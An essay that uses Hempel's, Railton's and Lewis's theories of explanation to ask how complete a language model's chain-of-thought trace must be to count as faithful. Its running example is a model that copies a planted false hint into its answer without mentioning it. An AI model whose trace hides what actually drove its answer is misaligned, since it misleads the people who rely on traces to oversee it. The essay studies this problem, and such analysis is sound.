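# How complete a model's reasoning trace must be, according to philosophical accounts of explanation

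## What a reasoning trace leaves out, and why a standard is needed

Many current large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some people read traces to check an answer, and others read them to find out how the model arrived at it. The second group needs to consider what the trace omits. Every trace omits nearly all of the computation behind it, so an omission is not a fault in itself, but some omissions mislead. Readers need a standard of completeness to tell which ones do. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation must contain, and their accounts offer several possible standards.

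### How a model produces a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers and puts them through a long series of matrix multiplications and simpler operations. Training sets the coefficients in these operations, which are called the model's parameters. The operations produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model produces both its reasoning trace and its answer this way.

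A model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A trace of 150 tokens therefore takes more than two trillion operations to produce, but the reader sees only the tokens. Because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, the same prompt can lead to different traces on different runs. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did for their first tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*

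Zaman and Srivastava write the process in two lines. For a model M and a prompt x, the trace c and the answer y are draws from two distributions:

c ~ M(· | x)

y ~ M(· | x, c)

The prompt x appears in the second line as well as the first, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without affecting the trace. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful traces, describes an ideal process in which the prompt affects the answer only through the trace. Its method only weakens the direct route from prompt to answer, since ordinary generation always leaves that route open.

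### The triangle example

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the school problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, working step by step. A typical trace runs as follows.

1. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides.
2. The problem gives two sides, 5 cm and 12 cm, so the hypotenuse is missing.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, a² + b² = c².
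4. c² = 25 + 144 = 169.
5. c = 13 cm.
6. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

If the prompt also contains a false hint, a line giving the sum of 5, 12 and 13 cm as 32 cm, the model may copy that line into step 6 and answer 32, with the first five steps unchanged and no mention of the hint. Barez and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a recorded run, though experiments with planted hints have produced the same pattern many times. Anyone who checks the addition will see that 32 is wrong, but they can't tell from the trace where the number came from.

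Six things may be missing from a trace of this kind:

- The hint. In the 32 case, removing it from the prompt would have changed the answer.
- Pythagoras' theorem. The trace above states it in step 3, but a model could go straight from the legs to 13 without naming it.
- The recalled fact that 12 squared is 144. Step 4 contains the number and no indication of whether the model retrieved it or worked it out.
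- The matrix multiplications that produced each token.
- The training history, that is, the texts and the rounds of adjustment that gave the parameters their values.
- The random draw that picked each word. Suppose that, with the hint in the prompt, "32" had a probability of 0.9 at the decisive point and "30" had 0.1. One run in ten would then have given the right answer.

Barez and colleagues describe how a model asked for the square root of 144 might, in parallel, retrieve 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a square-root procedure and match the question to similar ones from training. They cite a test in which Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace, and the model still answered 12. So a fact's presence in a trace is weak evidence that the answer depended on the model writing it there.

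### What "faithful" means

Researchers call a trace faithful when it correctly represents how the model reached its answer. Many published papers assume that traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and it labelled 21.7% of them as basing central claims on the trace showing how the model works. When the team labelled 100 papers by hand, their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale in 80% of cases.

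The term "faithful" is older than the practice of reading traces. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. An interpretation can be plausible but unfaithful, with serious consequences if, for example, a judge trusts it to explain why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness was probably unattainable. An interpretation approximates the model's process and so loses information, which means that a critic who looks long enough will find inputs on which the two diverge. They asked for a graded criterion that would tell researchers when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, and left the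 field to develop one.

Later definitions differ in what they count as an omission. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) sorts them by whether they concern the whole path from prompt through trace to answer or the dependence of one step on another. Completeness belongs mostly to the first group. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes it one of three conditions, and a trace meets it by capturing all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer. A trace that omits the hint is therefore incomplete. Omitting the matrix multiplications, the training history or the draw doesn't make a trace incomplete under this definition, because none of them is information in the prompt.

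*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, bases its definition on behaviour. The experimenter changes the factors in the prompt that the trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as the trace implies. This is a sensible way to test the factors a trace mentions, but a poor way to detect those it omits. If the legs change to 6 and 8 cm, the old hint no longer fits the problem, and the model may well answer 24, as the stated method implies. The trace then passes even though it still doesn't mention the hint.

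Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every failure to mention a hint as unfaithfulness. In their view, a trace compresses a computation spread over many parts of the model into a single line of prose, and a compressed account may be incomplete without being false. They propose that a trace is detailed enough for practical purposes if an outside observer can reproduce the model's prediction from it. They acknowledge that a trace could meet this standard and still omit the hint. The triangle example shows this, since anyone who reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" can predict the answer 32.

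Barez and colleagues give the most detailed definition. They say a faithful trace describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simpler causal model that corresponds to the detailed one. They divide this definition into four requirements.

Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step should not be in the trace. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning. The trace that answers 32 fails here, because its first five steps lead to 30. Completeness requires the trace to disclose "all critical causal aspects" of the conclusion. Soundness requires the reasoning to be correct by the relevant norms, such as those of logic or law.

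Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they describe soundness and the other three as "jointly necessary". If a model answered 32 because the prompt gave that figure, a trace that said so would report the cause accurately but reason badly. It would count as unfaithful if soundness were necessary. It therefore seems better to treat soundness as a merit separate from faithfulness.

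Completeness is the larger difficulty. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to state every internal computation, and they accept that it can be informative without matching the computation one-to-one. Whether a trace is complete therefore depends on what counts as "critical". Causal influence alone can't determine which omissions are acceptable, because the matrix multiplications influenced the answer at least as surely as the hint did. The version they circulated in 2025 required "all the relevant causal aspects". The newer wording sounds narrower, but neither version includes a test for which aspects qualify. The summary of the 2026 definition requires "all causally important factors", which leaves the same gap. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) try a prompt that instructs the model to leave out nothing "causally important"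 for its answer, but following that instruction requires already knowing which causes are important.

### Hempel on incomplete explanations

The philosopher Carl Hempel faced a version of this problem with scientific explanations. His covering-law account was long the main theory that other philosophers attacked or repaired. Peter Railton recalled in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy* (1989) that no new orthodoxy replaced it when it lost its dominance.

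Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are particular facts C₁, …, Cₖ and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ, and its conclusion E describes the thing to be explained (the explanandum). In the basic form of the model, E follows deductively from the premises, and at least one law must be necessary for the deduction. Hempel's example comes from John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles came out from under upturned glasses, grew, stopped and then shrank back. The particular facts include the heat of the glasses and the film of soapy water around their rims. The laws are those of gases and of heat exchange. Cool air under the glasses warmed and expanded, then cooled again, and anyone who knew the facts and the laws would have expected the bubbles to behave as they did.

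Hempel distinguishes asking why something is the case, which calls for an explanation, from asking why anyone should believe it, which calls for grounds. The six steps of the triangle trace are excellent grounds for believing that the perimeter is 30 cm, but they may not explain why the model answered 30. There are no good grounds for believing the answer 32, but there is still an explanation of why the model gave it, and the hint is part of that explanation.

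We can give a full covering-law explanation of a language model's output if we let the rules of the computation stand in for laws of nature. Someone who had the parameters, the prompt and a record of the random draws could deduce every token. The deduction would run to trillions of lines and include everything Hempel's account requires, but it would satisfy hardly anyone who wanted to know why the model answered 32.

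Hempel knew that actual explanations fall short of his model, and he classified the ways they do. When we say that butter melted because somebody put it in a hot pan, we leave out laws that everyone takes for granted. Hempel calls such an explanation elliptical and its incompleteness "harmless". Leaving the Pythagorean theorem or 12² = 144 unstated seems to be an omission of this kind.

A partial explanation has a more serious defect: it explains why some outcome of a certain kind occurred, but not why that particular one did. Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under a date in September. He traced the slip to a wish for that day to arrive, because business was slow and a patient was due then. Hempel replies that even if we grant a general law that slips express wishes, it follows only that Freud would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would write that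 date in that place. Similarly, saying that the model made an error in addition explains why its answer was wrong, but we have to add the hint to explain why the answer was 32.

An explanation can omit a cause and still be complete. Hempel imagines a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. Either the heating or the stretching is enough to explain why the rod grew longer, and he thinks the charge of incompleteness is "groundless" unless the question is how much longer it grew. On this view, a trace could be complete even if it gives only one of several parallel routes to √144 = 12. The causal relevance requirement suggests otherwise, because deleting a step makes no difference when another route leads to the same result.

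On Hempel's account, chance does not make an explanation incomplete either. Where the laws are statistical, he requires only that the premises make the outcome highly probable. If the hint made "32" ninety per cent likely, an explanation that cites the hint and omits the random draw is complete in his sense. In the one run in ten that produced 30 despite the hint, the same premises would not explain the answer, which is strange, since the process was the same both times.

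Hempel thinks two further demands for completeness are impossible to meet. One is to explain every aspect of a concrete event, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. Its aspects are endless, and include the temperature of the lava at every point and the fact that certain victims' remains are on display in Naples. Hempel concludes that we can explain only facts that a sentence states, such as the fact that the eruption lasted a certain number of hours. Likewise, nobody can completely explain a model's response if that means everything that went on in the machine during that minute, but the fact that the model answered 32 is something that can be explained. The other demand is that an explanation also explain every fact and law it cites, which starts a regress. For a model, this would mean going back to the training history to explain why the parameters have the values they have. Hempel's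 account gives no reason to go back that far unless someone asks about the parameters themselves.

Hempel uses the term "explanation sketch" for accounts too vague to be even partial explanations. *Explanation Sketches* (1965) quotes an earlier definition, in which a sketch indicates roughly which laws and conditions matter and needs "filling out" through further research. A trace that attributed the answer to something in the prompt, without specifying what, would be a sketch in this sense.

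These distinctions are useful, but Hempel offers no rule for applying them. He admits that deciding whether an account is elliptical, partial or a sketch takes judicious interpretation of what its author meant and took for granted. The covering-law model itself also has a well-known problem, which is that an argument can fit it without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives Wesley Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones does not. The deduction is valid and the generalisation true, but the pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant. A trace can fail in the same way. If the hint had given the correct sum and the model had simply copied it, the six steps would still lead validly to 30 without explaining why the model gave that answer.

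The encyclopedia also describes a reading of Hempel in which the full deduction is an ideal, and everyday explanations count as explanations because they convey part of it. We would then ask how much of that ideal a trace conveys. For the triangle, the ideal includes the deduction with trillions of lines.

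## Railton's ideal explanatory text as a measure of completeness

In *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981), Railton agrees with Hempel that science looks for laws, but denies that every successful explanation must state or imply one. An explanation can succeed by conveying part of a much longer account, which he calls the ideal explanatory text. If we measure reasoning traces against such a text, completeness becomes a matter of degree.

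### A schema for chance events

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, starts with chance events, because Hempel's demand for high probability left the improbable ones unexplained. He imagines a genuinely random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black stop. The same process makes the wheel land on red or on black, so it would be odd if we could explain one result but not the other.

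His alternative is a schema, which he works out for radioactive decay. The mean life of a uranium-238 nucleus is 6.5 billion years, so a given nucleus is very unlikely to decay in the next second, but now and then one does. A full explanation of such an event has five lines:

(a) a derivation of the law in (b) from physical theory

(b) ∀x ∀t [Fx,t → Prob(G)x,t = r], that is, anything that is F at a time has probability r of being G

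(c) Fe,t₀, that is, the thing e was F at time t₀

(d) Prob(G)e,t₀ = r, so e had probability r of being G

(e) (Ge,t₀), that is, e was in fact G

For the nucleus, F means being uranium-238 and free of outside radiation, and G means emitting an alpha particle within an interval of length τ. The probability r is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the decay constant of uranium-238. Line (a) uses the quantum theory of how a particle can tunnel through an energy barrier. Line (d) follows from (b) and (c) by deduction, but line (e) doesn't follow from the other lines, which is why Railton puts it in brackets. If it did, the decay would not have been a matter of chance. He concludes that explanations are accounts in which arguments are central, but which can contain more than arguments.

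The explanation is equally good whatever the value of r, as long as that value is correct. An occasional 30 despite the hint can therefore be explained as well as a 32.

### A continuum in place of a line

Hardly anyone fills in the whole schema. If somebody asks why a Geiger counter is clicking, a physicist may mention only that the rock next to it contains uranium. People leave out the laws because the audience already knows them or wouldn't follow them, or because nobody has discovered them yet. Railton thinks it would be far too strict to deny that such answers explain. He therefore replaces the line between explanation and non-explanation with a continuum that runs from statements with no explanatory information to the ideal text.

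Railton takes the term "explanatory information" from David Lewis, and defines it by imagining someone who understands all the vocabulary of the ideal text but doesn't know what the text contains. A statement carries explanatory information if it would reduce this person's uncertainty about the text by helping them answer questions about it correctly. The uranium answer does this because the uranium in the rock is part of the ideal text for the clicking. A statement can carry explanatory information even if no one recognises that it does.

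Railton places "Because it was unstable", as an explanation of why a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed, near the bottom of the continuum. It does, however, rule out a collision with another particle as the cause. He places the uranium answer a little higher. The explanation that a lobster is blue because of a very rare random mutation is higher still, since it identifies the process and roughly indicates its probability. Textbook treatments of alpha decay are near the top. If a model answered 32 and its trace contained only the statement that the figure came from the prompt, the trace would belong somewhere near the uranium answer, because it would identify one item in the ideal text but no mechanism.

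### What the ideal text contains

The ideal text for the outcome of a causal process gives a law-based account of every node and link in the network of causes leading to that outcome. It describes the mechanisms in full and derives all the laws from theory. Railton adds that the text is closed under causal dependence, reduction and supervenience. Closure under a relation means that if the text includes an item, it also includes everything to which the item bears that relation. He doesn't define the three relations, but they have fairly standard meanings.

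- An event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without it. Closure under causal dependence takes the text back in time, to the causes of the causes.
- A theory or property reduces to a more basic one that accounts for it, as the temperature of a gas reduces to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Closure under reduction takes the text down to more fundamental levels.
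- One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because two screens with identical pixels show identical pictures. Closure under supervenience brings in the underlying facts even where nobody has a theory that reduces one level to the other.

An ideal explanatory text would be infinite if time had no beginning or were infinitely divisible. If time is continuous, even an endless list might not be able to hold the text. Railton doesn't think this makes the ideal absurd, because scientists want to be able, in principle, to produce any part of such a text, not to write it all out. They divide the work. A chemist may not care where her reagents came from, while a geologist studies how those substances spread over the earth and a historian studies how people came across them. If nobody could fill in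 some parts even in principle, then to that extent we don't completely understand the event. People who could produce any part would still give short answers to suit the occasion.

### The ideal text for "30"

Suppose the prompt contains no hint and the model answers 30. One part of the ideal text describes the computation in terms of the problem. Perhaps something in the model corresponds to squaring the legs and adding the squares, or perhaps the model recognised 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides. Another part describes the internal components that retrieved or calculated 144. Lower-level parts describe the matrix multiplications, and then the transistors and the electrons in them. The text also covers earlier causes, including the prompt, the random draws, the training texts in which people had solved similar triangle problems, the way training adjusted the parameters, and the manufacture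 of the chips.

The ideal text therefore includes everything on the list of possible omissions, except the hint, which it includes only if the prompt contained one. Pythagoras' theorem is an odd case, because a theorem is not an event and doesn't cause anything. Its statement in the training data is a cause of the model's answer, but the theorem itself helps to explain why 30 is the correct perimeter, which is a different question from why the model answered 30.

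The model with 8 billion parameters performs about 2.4 trillion arithmetic operations to produce the trace of 150 tokens, because for each token the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. This count leaves out reading the prompt and comparing each token with earlier ones, which add little in a short text. The trace has six steps, or one for every 400 billion operations. Reading a list of the operations at one per second would take about 76,000 years, and the list would cover only one level of the ideal text.

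Anyone with the parameters, the prompt and a record of the random draws can compute any line of the text at the level of arithmetic, which no physicist can do for the molecules in a gas. Researchers find the level above hard, because there they would have to identify which of these operations amount to recalling that 12 squared is 144. Railton's condition covers every level of analysis, so we can have a perfect record of the arithmetic and still understand the answer poorly.

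### The milkweed and the random draw

Railton gives an example of a factor that makes an outcome less likely but still helps to explain it. A healthy milkweed plant has a .9999 probability of surviving the next 24 hours. Spraying it with herbicide changes its biochemical state and cuts that probability to .05, yet one sprayed plant is still standing the next day. The explanation is that the spraying left the plant with a .05 chance of survival and that, by chance, it survived. Railton includes the spraying in the explanation, though he is reluctant to call it a cause of the survival.

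The hint can play the same role as the herbicide. Suppose again that the hint gives "32" a probability of 0.9, and that the model would almost certainly have answered 30 without it. In the one run in ten that still gives 30, the hint belongs in the explanation because it lowered the probability of that answer to 0.1. A trace that reaches the right answer but omits the hint is therefore also incomplete. Hint tests that look for a mention only when the answer changes will miss this omission.

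We might still want to know why the model answered 30 rather than 32 on that run. Railton thinks this question has no answer if the process is truly chancy. A reason why one outcome occurred rather than the other would show that the process wasn't chancy. Even the ideal text contains no such reason, so omitting it doesn't make a trace incomplete.

Railton's treatment of the milkweed assumes that the herbicide's effect is genuinely probabilistic, and he wrote in 1978 that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". A language model's output normally isn't random in this sense. Sampling software uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed and produces a sequence that only looks random. Suppose the generator returns a number between 0 and 1, and the program writes "32" if the number is below 0.9 and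 "30" otherwise. If the generator returned 0.93, the seed and the generator's rule explain why it did, and so why the program wrote "30" rather than "32".

So the ideal text does contain a reason for the draw, and a trace that leaves it out omits something knowable. The model cannot supply that reason, because the random number generator runs outside the network, which receives only the token the program picked. An engineer who had logged the seed could supply it. If the program took its random numbers from a physical source of noise, the draw might be a matter of genuine chance, and the milkweed would then be an exact parallel.

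The figure of 0.9 remains informative even if the process is deterministic. Railton makes this point about the classical physics of gases, where statistical arguments show that widely different starting conditions lead to much the same result. He compares this with learning that, on some accounts of the First World War, a world war would have come even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. Similarly, 0.9 means that about nine seeds in ten would have produced "32" at that point. Most readers would learn more from that than from the seed itself, because it shows how little the answer depended on which seed was used.

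### What the measure can't rank

Railton admits that he has no way to measure how much information a statement carries about an ideal explanatory text. Information theory measures how rare a signal is, regardless of what it is about. He observes that a television test pattern can contain a lot of information in this sense but hardly any meaning. We could calculate the information in a reasoning trace exactly from the probabilities of its tokens, but a garbled trace would usually score higher than a clear one.

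He does offer a few rules. A statement is at least as informative as anything it implies, and a tautology carries no information. For two statements S and S* that are consistent with each other,

I(S & S*) = I(S) + I(S*) − overlap.

These rules rank two traces only if one contains everything in the other. Adding a true sentence about the hint to the trace that answers 32 produces a trace at least as informative as the original. But the rules can't rank the six steps that omit the hint against a single line stating that 32 came from the prompt, because neither implies the other. Anyone who wanted to know where 32 came from would still prefer the single line.

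Counting the possibilities that a statement excludes would not fully solve the problem. In a note, Railton imagines a statement that offers two alternatives, a very full description of the right text and a feeble description of an irrelevant one. This statement might exclude as many possibilities as a sketchy but correct description. A trace could similarly give a precise account of how the model copied the hint and then add "or else I made a slip in the addition". It would be true and quite specific, but the reader wouldn't know which alternative to believe.

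The account also counts trivial remarks as somewhat explanatory. Railton's own example is the remark that the ideal text for an alpha decay has more than a hundred words, which is true and reduces uncertainty about the text. He considers counting only information about the text's content, but decides against it because it helps to learn that the text for a decay has a probabilistic form. He accepts the trivial case and places it very low on the continuum. A worse case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If an event had no causes and fell under no laws, saying so would be maximally explanatory, because the ideal text would contain nothing else.

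The most serious problem for reasoning traces is that nothing in the ideal text marks one part as more important than another. The text includes the hint, but also the voltage across every transistor. Railton calls the uranium a "central feature" of the text for the clicking, and the spraying an "important factor" in the milkweed's survival, but he has no test for what is central or important. Barez and colleagues require a trace to disclose the "critical" causes, but they also give no test for which causes are critical. The encyclopedia questions whether an explanation in economics improves by conveying more of the underlying physics, since most of that physics is irrelevant detail.

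Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, thinks a division of labour can meet this kind of worry. The ideal text contains everything that is objectively relevant, while the reader's interests and background knowledge determine which parts are salient. The ideal text excludes an astrological explanation of President Kennedy's death because the positions of the planets at his birth are not relevant to it. It would also exclude a step that a model invented after reaching its answer by another route. But it doesn't help a model choose which true things to write, and that choice determines whether a trace is useful or misleading.

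Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, doubt that the ideal text helps even to exclude false explanations. Nobody can look it up, so people who judge an explanation have to rely on the scientific theories they currently accept. This objection is weak for the arithmetic operations a language model carries out, since anyone with the parameters can check them. It is much stronger for claims about what the model's components do. A complaint that a trace misdescribes how the model recalled 144 can be no more reliable than researchers' methods for finding out how it did so. Lloyd and Anderson also suggest that a short answer may be fully explanatory in the context in which someone asks for it, in which case falling short of the ideal text would not be a defect.

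### Cohnitz's defence of the ideal

In *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, Cohnitz defends the ideal text against Robert Batterman, who argued that some good explanations can't be part of one. Batterman's example is a game with a three-sided die. The player numbers the corners of a triangle, starts at one of them, rolls the die and puts a dot halfway between the current position and the corner with the number rolled. The next move starts from the new dot. After many rolls, the dots nearly always form the same pattern of triangles within triangles. An ideal text for one game would explain every roll and every dot, but it wouldn't explain why games in general produce this pattern. Batterman explains that with the strong law of large numbers, a theorem about long series of independent trials.

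Cohnitz replies that Batterman has changed the explanandum. Railton's schemas for causal and chance events explain particular facts, and a regularity needs its own text. If the regularity is a deterministic law stated in statistical language, other laws will imply it. If it is only a report of how the games turned out, the texts for all the games together will explain it. This second option is hard to accept, because a thousand separate accounts of a thousand games need not show what the games have in common. But the distinction between explaining a particular fact and explaining a regularity is sound, and it applies to language models. A trace could explain completely why the model answered 32 on this occasion without explaining why models so often adopt answers planted in a prompt.

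Cohnitz also makes the ideal more definite. He treats the explanatory information in a statement as the set of possibilities about the text that the statement rules out. He writes out Railton's schema for deterministic events, whose first line derives the law from the underlying mechanism. He then makes two claims he calls "mildly reductionistic". The first is that when one mechanism reduces to a more fundamental one, any explanation that refers to the fundamental mechanism contains more information about the ideal text. The second is that an explanation with more information about the text has more explanatory value. He regards the first as a definition and the second as a substantive thesis that Batterman failed to refute. His title refers to how each explanation leaves us wanting a deeper one.

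The two claims give the wrong result as a standard for traces. The model's copying of the hint presumably reduces to matrix multiplications, so an account of the multiplications would have more explanatory value than the statement that the model copied the hint. Cohnitz could answer that the statement suits most readers better. He accepts that people sometimes have good practical reasons to give explanations that are literally false, and he distinguishes those reasons from explanatory value. But then practical reasons alone determine what a trace should include. His defence, if it succeeds, shows that the ideal text leaves nothing out, but not that a trace improves whenever it conveys more of that text.

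### Answering questions in place of a longer trace

Railton's point about ability suggests that a short trace would leave out little that matters if the model could correctly answer any follow-up question. The six steps, plus a reliable answer to "Did anything else affect the total?", might serve a reader better than a trace ten times as long. We would then judge completeness by how much of the ideal text a reader could get from the trace and the later answers together.

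The later answers would have to be about the computation that produced the original answer. When a reader asks a model how it arrived at 144, the model performs a new computation on the conversation so far. It has the words of the prompt and the trace, and depending on its design it may reuse some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens. It doesn't receive the list of probabilities that the program drew "32" from. Learning to continue human text also doesn't ensure that the model uses the stored numbers to describe what it did. It may write "I multiplied 12 by 12" because that is how people explain such a step.

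A follow-up answer counts as part of the ideal text only if the earlier computation, or a record of it, affects the answer in a way that makes it accurate. Researchers could test this by changing the computation but not the visible text. They might suppress a component that retrieves 144, so that the model has to work the number out, and then ask again how it got there. If the model gives the same answer in both cases, it isn't reporting what happened. They could test answers about the hint by asking whether the model would have answered differently without that line, then deleting the line and running the model again. They would need to try many kinds of question, since Railton's ideal is the ability to produce any part of the text, and a model that describes its recall accurately might still be wrong about the influence of a hint.

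Railton attributes this ability to a community of scientists with different interests, and the people around a model could similarly share it, so the model itself doesn't have to have it. A developer who keeps the prompt, the exact version of the model and the seed can repeat the computation and let researchers examine it. Training records would help explain where the parameters came from. Most readers of a trace have access to none of this, so they depend on the model's answers or on someone else's willingness to investigate.

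Readers also have to know what to ask. If the hint was in a document the reader never saw, the reader could ask about each of the six steps and get an honest answer every time without learning that the hint existed. Asking whether anything missing from the trace had changed the model's answer might reveal the hint. To answer, the model would have to pick out the hint from everything else in the ideal text, and Railton's account includes no method for doing that.

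## Lewis on causal histories and the ways an explanation can fall short

Like Railton, David Lewis thinks an explanation conveys a little about something too large to state in full, though for Lewis this is a network of events rather than a text made of arguments. *Causal Explanation* (1986) holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. It also lists seven ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory, which help show what is wrong with the trace that answers 32.

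### The structure of a causal history

Lewis's main example is a car crash. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause the crash. Without any one of them, it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each of these causes has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash. These causal chains converge on the crash, but they can also branch. The driver's childhood made him reckless, and his recklessness led to both his drunkenness and his bald tyre.

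The chains are also dense, so there are usually further links between any two we mention. The corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve. The swerve, the tyre and the ice caused a skid, and the skid and the drink caused the driver to brake, which made matters worse. This account covers only the most noticeable stages of the last second before the crash. There is also no single right way to divide the history into causes. The baldness of the tyre consists of the baldness of its inner half and the baldness of its outer half, so we could count it as one cause or two.

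Lewis defines an event's causal history as the event and its parts, everything they causally depend on, everything those causes depend on in turn, and nothing else. He counts an effect as causally dependent even if it could still have happened without the cause, as long as it would have been much less likely.

The causal history of the answer 32 includes the hint, the matrix multiplications, the random draw and the training. It includes the recall of 144 only if the answer depended on that recall, which is doubtful if the model copied 32 from the prompt. Pythagoras' theorem is not part of the history because it isn't an event.

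Railton would include the hint in the explanation of the run that gives 30 despite the hint, as he includes the herbicide in the milkweed case. But the hint doesn't seem to be a cause of 30 under Lewis's definition, because 30 would have been more likely without it. If so, a trace could leave out the hint without omitting a cause of the answer.

### Forms of explanatory information

We can give information about a causal history without naming a cause. Lewis describes several forms it can take, and a trace could contain a sentence of each kind:

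- Naming a cause: "I answered 32 because a line in the prompt gave that total."
- Tracing a chain: "I read the total in the prompt, copied it into step 6 and repeated it as my answer."
- Stating that some cause of a certain kind exists: "Something in the prompt besides the lengths of the legs affected my total."
- Describing an overall pattern, perhaps by analogy: "I got the total the way a pupil does who copies from a neighbour."
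- Stating what was not a cause: "I did not get the total by adding the sides."

Lewis's example of the last form is a CIA man who was present when a head of state dropped dead. Someone who calls this a coincidence is saying that no plot brought him there. Hempel would call the third sentence on the list an explanation sketch. For Lewis, it already gives explanatory information, though not much.

Mathematics can also convey causal information, but only indirectly. A physicist may explain why a beam of light crossing a block of glass passed through a certain point by citing the principle that light takes the path requiring the least time. The principle doesn't describe what caused the beam to take that path, but Lewis argues that anyone likely to hear the explanation already knows roughly how glass bends light, and so can infer something about the causes. Similarly, "by Pythagoras' theorem"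 gives a reader information about how the model reached 13 only if the reader can assume that the model's computation followed the theorem, and often the reader is trying to find out whether it did.

### Whether less than naming a cause can explain

In the encyclopedia article *Causal explanation*, Skow compares why-questions with the question "Who came to the party?" The reply "Some people from Massachusetts" is a partial answer, even though it doesn't identify any guest. Skow also states Lewis's test precisely. A complete hypothesis about an event's causes lists certain events and adds that nothing else was a cause. A statement is a partial explanation if it rules out at least one such hypothesis.

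This standard is easy to meet. Lewis thinks that even the proverbial doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" meets it. The remark rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. But some remarks still fail to meet the standard. Skow (2014), in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, discusses the claim that a flagpole's cause produced a pole able to cast a shadow of a certain length. This is a fact about the cause, but it doesn't narrow down what the cause was. A trace that contained only "my computation led to 32" would fail for the same reason.

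In the same article, Skow defends partial explanations that don't identify a cause. A window breaks, and only Huey, Dewey and Louie were near enough to have thrown a rock at it. The fact that Dewey didn't throw one, but one of the other two did, partly explains the breakage. If this is right, "I did not get the total by adding the sides" partly explains the answer 32.

The encyclopedia article raises two objections to Lewis's account. The first is that "The window broke because there are no ghosts" passes his test, because it rules out every hypothesis that includes a ghost. Lewis's defenders can reply that the sentence sounds false only because everyone already knows there are no ghosts. The second objection concerns uncaused events, which are also a problem for Railton's account. The same reply doesn't work here, because learning that a radium atom's decay had no cause might be surprising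 and still not explain the decay.

*There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* adds an objection that matters more for traces. A falling barometer doesn't explain a storm, since a change in the atmosphere causes both. But it passes Lewis's test, because it rules out every history in which the cause of the storm also made the barometer rise. A trace can be like the barometer. If a model had settled on 32 before it wrote anything and would have given that answer whatever steps it wrote, the steps and the answer would be two effects of the same computation. The steps would still rule out the histories that would have produced different steps, so by Lewis's test they would partly explain the answer even though they played no part in producing it.

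The article's remedy is to distinguish narrowing down a history from specifying part of it. If someone asks what's for dinner, "Not pizza" narrows down the menu, while "There will be potatoes" gives part of it. Only information of the second kind would count as a partial explanation. Skow later took a stricter view than Lewis's in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, which defends the theory that the reasons why an event occurred are its causes.

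The stricter views seem better for deciding whether a trace has explained an answer, because under looser ones almost any text a model writes would qualify. But a trace can be useful without explaining the answer. For example, a reader who learned that the model had not added the sides would at least know to check the total.

### Seven ways to explain unsatisfactorily

Lewis's seven defects apply as follows to the trace that ends with "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and never mentions the hint.

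1. The information is false. Someone who reads step 6 as a report of what the model did will believe that it added the sides and got 32. The earlier steps may be accurate, so the report may be only partly false.
2. The information is true, but there is too little of it, or it leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another. Even if the first five steps describe how the model reached 13, they tell us hardly anything about how it got from there to 32.
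3. The information is true, but the explainer had no good reason to believe it. The first five steps might match the computation only because people write solutions that way and the model learned to imitate them.
4. The information is stale. A geometry teacher learns nothing from the first five steps.
5. The information isn't the kind the recipient wants. Someone who asks where 32 came from gets five steps about the hypotenuse.
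6. The recipient can't take the information in, or doesn't believe it. This trace is short and clear, so it doesn't have this defect. A trace that mentioned the hint once in forty pages would.
7. The recipient starts with a false belief, and the explainer doesn't correct it. Most people who see three lengths followed by a total will assume that the model added them. The trace does nothing to change their minds.

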